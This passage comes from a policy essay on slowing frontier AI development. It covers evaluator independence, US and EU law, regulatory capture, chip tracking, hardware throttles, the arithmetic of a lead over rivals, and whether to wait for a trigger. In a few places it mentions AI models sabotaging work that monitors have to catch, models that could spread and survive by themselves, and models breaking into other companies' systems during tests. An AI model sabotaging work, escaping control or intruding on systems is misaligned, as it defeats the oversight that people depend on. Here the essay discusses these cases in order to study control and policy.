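Their influence therefore depends on whom they can tell, and Amodei's definition doesn't specify who receives the incident reports. This mattered in METR's autumn assessment because Anthropic could redact the evidence before publication. Such control is normal in the industry, and all twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

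Some companies have promised to inform governments directly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its second-lowest level of safeguards. xAI's policy protects whistleblowers who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. Embedded evaluators would need at least the same protection, and would preferably also have a duty to report.

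Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent even then. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the law requires it. He also sees a problem with pay. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators who earn the same will probably get the money from people invested in Anthropic's success. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud, one of the largest in American history.

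METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, which answers part of the objection, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to carry it out. A law could go further by charging each company a fee, having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators, and barring them from working for the company for a year or two afterwards. The agency would receive the full report, and the company could ask for redactions only in the public version. The law could also give the agency the power to stop a training run, which the evaluators would still lack.

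### Laws, pledges and proposals

Governments currently have few powers over the pace of AI development:

| Measure | Status | What officials can order | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Publication of a safety policy | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Law | Limits on a model's access to the European market | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
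| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Nothing | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | A block on risky training | Undecided |

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give their safety policies to the EU's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

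Mehta notes that the law imposes some duties during development but mostly doesn't cover tools that a company builds only for its own use. This is a large gap for a slowdown, because the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but could not stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala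 (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, states that it creates no legally binding rules. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and leaving room for later federal legislation.

In December the White House said that the six companies in the accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. For now, an auditor who finds a problem can't make the company slow down. The audits could still help a later slowdown law, because auditors who already know a company's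 systems could start measuring its safety margin sooner.

Amodei's November proposal would give the government the missing power to block a model whose safeguards had not kept up. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability alone isn't enough. Courts award damages after something has gone wrong, and a company that has lost control of a powerful model may be unable to pay.

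A power to block training also needs an agency able to use it. Mehta suggests two parts of the US Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate them. Neither can currently require companies to report AI incidents or punish those that don't. In 2025 the administration also refocused CAISI on standards and innovation. Its testing focuses on hacking, biological and chemical risks, so it would have to build expertise on models that speed up AI research.

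Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date, while broad principles adapt better but leave companies unsure what to do. Because regulators know less than companies, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that an inexperienced regulator start mostly with principles, watch closely how companies apply them, urgently build expertise, and add rules over time.

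A slowdown law probably can't begin with general principles and leave all its specific rules for later. Even under a sensible principle such as "keep an adequate safety margin", a company could dispute the word "adequate" for longer than the margin lasts. The trigger for slowing down should therefore be a specific rule from the start, even a crude one that the regulator revises often. The condition for resuming development can start as a general principle, because a company that wants to resume has a strong incentive to supply evidence quickly.

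### Capture, self-interest and abuse

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had argued more fully in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Critics outside the administration also object to the exemption, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

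The danger is real, and it depends on the details of the rule. If complying costs $20 million a year, it would take 2% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on research, but 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. Mehta would therefore match the requirements to a company's capability and size, and let start-ups test products under lighter supervision. To keep officials independent, Mehta proposes a waiting period before they can join AI companies, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff for the regulator to check companies' claims itself.

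A limit on capability is also an odd way to protect the leading company, because the company with the best model reaches the limit first and has to wait while its rivals catch up. The leader does gain some security, since its rivals can't overtake it either. President Trump has objected that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", but a rule that did that couldn't easily protect them as well.

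Ferguson's suspicion applies most strongly to an antitrust exemption without a public regulator, because the companies would then decide among themselves how fast to develop AI. If a government set the condition for a slowdown and ordered it, the companies wouldn't need the exemption.

Karpf's objection is about who writes the rules. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale.

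Mandatory testing would be useful even if Anthropic could comply more easily than its competitors. Karpf's own point about bank supervisors supports legislation, which Amodei asked for in November. They still disagree about how much influence the industry should have over the details, and on this Karpf has the better case. Anthropic can supply measurements and explain how a throttle would affect its research, but it shouldn't choose the threshold that triggers it, because a small change in that number could decide whether its next model goes ahead.

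Mehta warns of the opposite danger, that the regulator could abuse its power. A government could use safety reports to spy on what companies can do, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their models, or punish a company that has fallen out of favour. Good intentions at the start offer little protection, because a later government could inherit and misuse a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily. The power to block training would make the problem worse, because an official could cite safety to stop one company's run while letting a rival's continue.

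Mehta's first remedy is to collect less information. Reports would describe a model's dangerous abilities and its security but leave out the model itself, users' data and commercial secrets. Officials who used the information for anything else would face penalties. This fits well with embedded evaluators, who can examine a model on the company's premises and pass on only the results. Mehta also proposes that an oversight board, with seats for companies and civil society, publish reports on how officials used the data.

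The most important safeguard on the blocking power is a published numerical trigger that applies to every company in the same way, because it leaves an official less room to single out a company. Mehta would also let companies challenge the regulator's decisions in court. The safety margin could run out before a verdict, so the slowdown order would have to take effect at once, with a hearing within weeks and compensation for any company the regulator had stopped without good grounds.

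## Verifying a slowdown and keeping rivals in it

If one country slows its AI companies while another continues at full speed, the second eventually takes the lead. Neither is likely to hold back for long without evidence that the other is doing the same. Inspectors would have to check where each country's AI chips are, what the chips are running, and whether the restricted research has moved elsewhere.

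### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow every new chip from a handful of factories to a registered data centre.

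Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellite images reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who hides a site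 could keep 10,000 to 100,000 chips undetected.

If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, a site with 10,000 of them would complete 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer operations than that, so a country with equally good algorithms could train a model near the frontier at a site that satellites might miss.

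A trusted server could check the location of a known chip by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 km away. A slow reply is inconclusive, since a poor connection could also cause it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

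*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers simpler checks. An auditor could direct a live video tour of a data centre, or ask a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. A buyer who has secretly resold them can't comply. These checks only detect violations, so a government would also need investigators and penalties.

### Checking what the chips are running

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are also the least developed. The table gives Ansari's ratings for six of the main ones:

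| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | A site draws the steady load of a large cluster | Whether the work is AI training or, say, climate simulation | Usable now, but coarse |
| Workload classifiers | A cluster is training a model | Training disguised as other work | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Activity between visits or at other sites | Usable now |
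| Reply timing | A chip is near a given server | What the chip is doing | Near-term |
| Proof of training | A declared run happened as described | Undeclared runs | Needs research |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | What the operations were for | Needs research |

Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but in data centres whose users weren't trying to hide anything. An owner who wanted to hide training could make it much harder to detect, and researchers haven't systematically tested how much harder.

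In a proof of training, the developer saves copies of its model during the run. A verifier then repeats the steps between two copies and checks that the results match. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original run, so the method in *Training Witnesses* (2026) checks a random sample. If 5 percent of the recorded steps were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false step 95 percent of the time.

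Detecting an undeclared run inside a declared data centre needs a different check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between the data centre and the outside world to record a digital fingerprint of the traffic. Verifiers could later replay the recorded inputs on a separate cluster and see whether they produce the recorded outputs. The design focuses on customers' requests to language models, and it depends on physical inspections to ensure nobody has installed a secret transmitter.

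All these methods suit a ban better than a partial limit. If a treaty forbids large training runs, a single run proves a violation. Under a cap on compute for AI research, some of that training is legal, so inspectors have to measure how much there is and judge what it is for. They would need audited disclosures from inside each company as well as readings from the chips.

### Research that moves elsewhere

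Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a ban on research. About half the algorithmic advances Barnett counted needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

The researchers are easier to find than the chips, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward those who report a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes asylum for a whistleblower's family. Legal powers to inspect may achieve little on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any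 site, which the inspected country can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

One of Scher's better ideas is to look for secret research by searching the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Inspectors could do this themselves or use an AI tool that keeps the code confidential. Many methods work in small experiments but fail at large scale, so a secret laboratory would want to test its discoveries on a large cluster, and inspectors may already be monitoring the one it chooses. An effective new algorithm would be strong evidence of forbidden research under a ban, but under a slowdown that permits some capability research, it would be evidence only if companies had to register their methods in advance. A country with a large secret data centre would escape this check.

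Whistleblowers and interviews also become much less useful once AI models can do the research, because a secret programme would then need chips but hardly any people who might report it.

### How governments could lose the ability to slow AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in August 2026, warns more broadly that governments may no longer be able to restrain AI development by the time they want to. It lists 15 ways this could happen and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can spread and survive by itself.

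Barnett points to four current trends:

- AI chips are spreading to more countries and owners, through smuggling and ordinary sales.
- Researchers are getting better at distributed training, in which many small sites train one model together.
- Companies are racing to automate AI research.
- Models are becoming more capable and could soon be catastrophically dangerous.

Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far more sites. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run the finished model. The files of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No known method can prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

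Better algorithms have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes a site with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect. A site with 1,000 chips would be enough in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest.

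Barnett wants governments to start building several things now:

- **A record of existing chips.** Governments would look for stockpiles at home and abroad, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** Export controls would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.
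- **Monitoring that can withstand attacks by states.** Today's methods are mostly prototypes.
- **Information about AI capabilities.** Developers would have to report dangerous abilities, incidents and their stocks of hardware.
- **Diplomacy with China.** The two governments could begin by exchanging the locations of their major data centres.

The case for building these early is strong, because a government can count chips and fund research on monitoring without committing to a slowdown. Barnett notes that slowing development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. The paper is less useful for judging how much time is left, since it gives no deadline and Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Some of the measures would also have a drawback, because universities and start-ups that rented all their computing power would depend on a few large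 companies.

### Chips that slow down on command

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published by Princeton University researchers in July 2026, presents a design for chips whose AI performance an authority could reduce while they are running. A chip's arithmetic units can work only as fast as data reaches them, so the design restricts the chip's memory. It can shrink the cache (a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares), lengthen the delay in reaching it, or limit how often it returns data. It can also limit access to the smaller memories beside the processing cores.

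The researchers simulated these limits on a model of Nvidia's A100 chip, using calculations typical of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Mixtral. A language model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time, and the two phases use memory differently. The table shows how much speed each phase lost when the researchers cut a resource to one eighth, or made the delay eight times as long:

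| Resource restricted | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| Rate of cache replies | 66% | 19% |
| Access to local memory | 63% | 17% |

The cut in speed of up to 80 percent applies to one phase at a time, so an authority would have to combine limits to slow both severely. The slowdown settles within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond. Six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing, mostly lost far less speed. Each mechanism would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip with billions of transistors.

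The engineering is promising, but the simulations covered only finished models answering prompts, not training. Training, like reading a prompt, multiplies large matrices, so similar losses are plausible. Even then, an 80 percent cut in speed would stretch a 30-day training run to 150 days, and a company with five times as many chips could still finish in 30. The chip also can't distinguish capability research from safety research, so someone would have to decide which chips to slow.

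The Princeton design leaves that decision to a "trusted authority", which would send a cryptographically signed command. Ansari expects the main objection to remote switches to be political, because whoever controls them gains power over other countries. If the United States and China each held a key and slowing the chips required both, either country could prevent a slowdown by refusing. If one key were enough, either could cripple the other's AI services in a dispute.

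In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance unless the licensing authority renews its licence. If renewal required approval from both governments, a disagreement between them would slow AI in both countries rather than lift the limits. That favours safety, but it also lets either government shut down everyone's AI by not responding to a renewal request. Nobody has built a prototype of such shared control.

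Chips already sold lack the necessary circuits, and software can't add them. For built-in meters, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have them. If throttles took equally long, they would be ready in five and a half to eight years, far too late for the slowdowns now under discussion. Chips without throttles would then supply a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If that power doubled every six months, their share would fall to a sixteenth two years after sales of them stopped. But most of the 20 million older chips might still work, and a secret site with 10,000 chips would need only one in every 2,000 of them.

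### How much delay a lead can buy

Verification takes time to build, and a leading country may want to slow down before it is ready. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, meaning that its rival would need six months at its normal pace to reach the leader's present level. If the leader pauses completely and the rival continues, they are level after six months. If the leader works at half speed, the rival takes 12 months to draw level:

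months until level = lead ÷ (1 − leader's speed)

A leader that develops at half speed for 12 months makes six months' worth of progress, so it delays its own development by only six months. Slowing more gently spreads the same total delay over a longer period. A leader that is six months ahead and wants to keep two months of that lead can delay by at most four months.

The answer changes if the rival depends on copying. Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from its own research, while the other half comes from the leader and slows down with it. When the leader works at half speed, the rival then works at three quarters of its normal speed:

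| Leader's speed | Months until level, independent rival | Months until level, half-dependent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 6 | 12 |
| Half speed | 12 | 24 |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 | 48 |
| **Total delay gained** | **6** | **12** |

The longest a leading developer can delay before a rival catches up equals its lead divided by the share of the rival's progress that the rival makes on its own. If that share is a quarter, a developer with a six-month lead can delay for two years.

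Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on the American models' answers) and worse algorithms to steal. The example probably overstates the benefit, however, because a rival with less to copy would put more effort into its own research. A rival that stole the leader's best model on the first day would erase the lead at once. Even a rival that copied nothing would catch a paused leader in three months instead of six if its own AI doubled the pace of its research.

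Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the only recent estimate of the actual lead in months, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In late 2025 they thought that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Gan's scenario allows 12 months. In December 2026, Lifland gave no figure but wrote that the lead was nowhere near the "many years" of slowdown that he thinks safety requires.

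Chip controls affect how fast China can progress on its own. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million frontier chips, or 5.5 percent of the world's total, though this excludes chips they rent abroad. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful", despite resale through third countries. If controls reduced an independent rival's pace by a quarter, the leader in the example could pause for eight months instead of six.

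Anthropic likewise describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic gains commercially when Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but the ownership figures support its claim about computing power. They don't show how many months of lead the controls have added.

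### What countries might agree to

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a halt rather than a slowdown. A council led by the United States and China would govern it and invite other countries to join. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models, but research towards superintelligence would be illegal.

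The numbers are reasonably consistent. At the training speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then two years later the same chips could take under seven months to train a model as good as one that takes 10^24 operations today, so the halt also needs the ban on research.

Other proposals put the ban much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A high limit is easier to verify, because a secret site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. But a limit low enough to exclude dangerous models may force inspectors to search for hidden sites.

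Countries that break the draft agreement or refuse to join would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and as a last resort, members could disrupt their AI projects. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers (who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) have a record of success over several years, experts agree their methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls against misuse. They admit that the plan gives up the American lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They also warn that a deal between the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

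The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international programme to control the pace of frontier AI development, as part of a wider set of policies. In Plan A, countries coordinate before any of them introduces serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic measures. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. Either Plan A or MIRI's agreement, which the group calls Plan S, would be an acceptable result. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would fall back on Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing the race and trying to slow China down.

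In November Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls in place. On 6 December he qualified this position. He opposed a pause by the United States alone and called the chances of China joining a global one "very low", but said "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that the pause would have to be verifiable.

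Amodei and Lifland both support a verified pause with China, but they disagree about whether the United States should stop first and how much time safety needs. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. With a six-month lead, the United States could take an extra year without losing its lead only if at least half of China's progress depends on copying, and two years only if at least three quarters does. Unless the lead is longer than six months, gaining the time Amodei wants would probably also require an agreement with China, or much tighter controls on chips and theft.

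A unilateral pause would be a credible sign that the United States was willing to give up an advantage, but it would use up the US lead while talks went on. If China were an independent rival six months behind and the talks took nine months, the United States would fall behind before they ended. Developing AI at half speed would leave it with a quarter of its original lead after nine months and would still show some of that willingness.

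According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has already taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Exchanging data-centre locations, as Barnett suggests, would be a sensible next step because each country could use its own satellites to check the other's list for sites above 10 megawatts.

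## Whether to wait for a trigger or slow down now

A trigger makes sense only if development can safely continue at nearly full speed until it fires. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that relies partly on a trigger. Westover (2026) argued the same day, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, that waiting for one is a mistake.

### The argument for a conditional rule

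Under Amodei's last principle, a qualified agency would block the training or deployment of any model that reached certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the wording that Lifland quotes. The case for a rule like this has three premises:

1. Slowing AI development has real costs.
2. The danger of a model depends on its safeguards as well as its ability.
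3. A rule that depends on both slows development only when the safeguards have fallen behind.

If all three are true, the rule protects people as well as an immediate slowdown would, and they give up less for it.

Few people dispute that slowing down has drawbacks. In the September essay, Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

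The second premise is more controversial. Amodei says the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on what developers do. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's precautions, and the risk of losing control of it depends partly on how carefully people trained it and how well they can see what it is doing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Nobody knows whether they will work on much stronger ones. If they don't, a strict version of the rule would still be safe because the agency would never approve the model, but an agency that wrongly trusted the safeguards could approve a dangerous one.

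The rule also gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but only one has a monitor that reliably catches sabotage. A compute cap would slow both equally, while Amodei's rule would block only the company without the monitor. Amodei considered both approaches in September. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds for this reason.

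The third premise is incomplete. It allows a slowdown only when the safeguards fall behind, but a safe rule must also ensure that development slows every time they do. That requires people to notice in time and act, and Westover doubts that either will happen.

### Westover's case against waiting

Westover criticises a scheme in which a company must show, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the safety case unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei's rule also covers training and security, so some of Westover's objections do not apply to it.

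Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may go over it, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A regulator can set the trigger early enough to allow for its reaction time and measurement error. This covers delays that people can estimate, but not the risk that a method of slowing down fails because nobody has tried it while development is moving fast. The best remedy is to try such methods now on a small scale. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it lets the company practise slowing down.

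A rule about deployment also does not prevent theft. A company can discover a better training method without deploying a dangerous model, and a spy can take that method to a developer with no safeguards. Westover argues that even a magic box that identified every dangerous deployment would not prevent this. Amodei's rule does better, because poor security would count against a model. But this would apply only once the model had passed a threshold, and the methods may be worth stealing long before then.

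Security is imperfect now. In October, researchers at the start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, though they did not reach model weights or source code, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Westover concedes that stronger models might help companies secure their systems, so it could make sense to wait until they can before pausing. But the same models could also help thieves.

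Promises to stop later are hard to believe, as Anthropic showed when it replaced its pause commitments in February. A US law would solve this problem for American companies by requiring them to stop. It would do less to reassure China, because Congress could repeal it. Westover argues that a company that slows down now shows it is serious by making a real sacrifice. Nobody knows when a trigger would fire, so it could also leave too little time to negotiate. Governments could start talks before then, but they could offer only a promise to stop later.

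Blocking deployments could also lead the public to underestimate what AI can do. If a bad test result can stop a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid tests that might produce one and to release fewer models. The mandatory testing Amodei proposes would make tests harder to avoid, but it wouldn't remove the reason to release fewer models.

Westover also objects to Amodei's rule on the grounds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and there is no good answer to this yet. In principle, the lack of a safety case should stop every such model, but Westover expects auditors to approve models they should have stopped, because without an accepted standard they would have to rely on their own judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue. The company would then carry on as before, but with official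 approval. Regulators could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

Westover admits that the scheme might instead pause development for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. This risk and the risk that auditors will approve too much have the same cause. Without a standard, an auditor can approve almost anything or almost nothing, depending on how strict they are. A scheduled review limits the harm from strictness. A regulator could limit leniency by replacing part of the general safety case with narrow tests, such as the share of hidden sabotage attempts that a monitor must catch. This is only a partial answer, because narrow tests miss the dangers nobody thought to test for.

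Westover would start with a crude limit that requires no judgement about a particular model's risk. One option is to ban companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Compared with using its newest models, a company under this ban would do research at half the speed if better models double research speed every six months, and at less than 2 percent of the speed if they double it every month. Other options are to ban the use of models made after January 2026 for AI research, or to cut the computing power for that research sharply, perhaps to zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and alignment, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would try to negotiate an international ban.

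Westover's evidence that full speed is unsafe consists of the Hugging Face attack and the companies' security failures. These incidents are a good reason for some slowdown now, but a regulator can't determine from them whether to choose a six-month lag or a complete stop.

### The case against slowing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people alive today, only fairly short slowdowns are worthwhile. The longest would last perhaps a few years and would start once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safely. Carlsmith explains that the argument assumes safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve human life, so anyone who dies while waiting for it loses a great deal. A year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by enough to make up for the deaths in that year.

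Suppose superintelligence built today had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. A person alive now would then have an 80 percent chance of living to benefit from it. If 0.75 percent of people die each year, waiting a year reduces that chance by 0.6 percentage points (0.75 percent of 80). The year is worth it if safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than that. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions:

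| Who faces the delay | Background risk per year | Reduction needed if AI risk is 20% | Reduction needed if AI risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 0.6 points | 0.08 points |
| People alive today, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 2 points | 0.25 points |
| Human civilisation, Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 0.01 points |

Carlsmith divides roughly 60 million deaths a year by a population of 8 billion, while Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. The annual death rate is the better figure for a delay of a year or two. The last row uses the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation.

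These thresholds are low, even though the calculation favours speed by assuming that safe superintelligence would end all the background risks at once. Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile, especially for anyone who cares about future generations. That conclusion depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If it made none, more people would die because of the delay and superintelligence would be no safer.

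The same reasoning counts against very long slowdowns. Researchers will probably make the easiest safety improvements first, and once another year of delay would reduce the risk by less than the threshold, it does more harm than good. Carlsmith therefore criticises demands for a formal proof of safety, or for near-complete agreement among experts, before development resumes. The world could also become more dangerous during the slowdown, for instance if existing AI made it easier to engineer a pandemic.

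Some opponents add that researchers learn little from extra time alone. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, and much of their theory has been hard to apply since. This was a strong argument against stopping in 2020, but it is much weaker now that researchers have plenty of real failures to study, such as models breaking into other companies' systems during tests.

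The main objection in Washington to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in two television interviews in September, warning about China and saying that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Companies have the same worry about each other. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

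People often describe this race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence, 60 percent if the rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

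To compare the choices, count extinction as 0, a world led by your country as 1 and a world led by the rival as *v*. Assume that if both hold back, the surviving world is worth the average of 1 and *v*. When the rival holds back, your two options are worth:

- rushing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back: 0.9 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2

If the rival holds back, holding back too is better as long as *v* is above one ninth. Rushing would be better only for a country that considered its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction. If the rival rushes, however, rushing too is better, since coming first is both safer and more valuable. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, and which one happens can depend on what each side expects the other to do.

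The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. A government that put the risk from rushing at 2 percent would rush, even if holding back removed the risk entirely, unless it valued its rival's world at least 96 percent as much as its own. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describes President Trump's position as "all gas, no brakes" and says Trump has no interest in worrying about dystopian risks. If either government takes that position, persuading it that the danger is real matters more than offering it a treaty.

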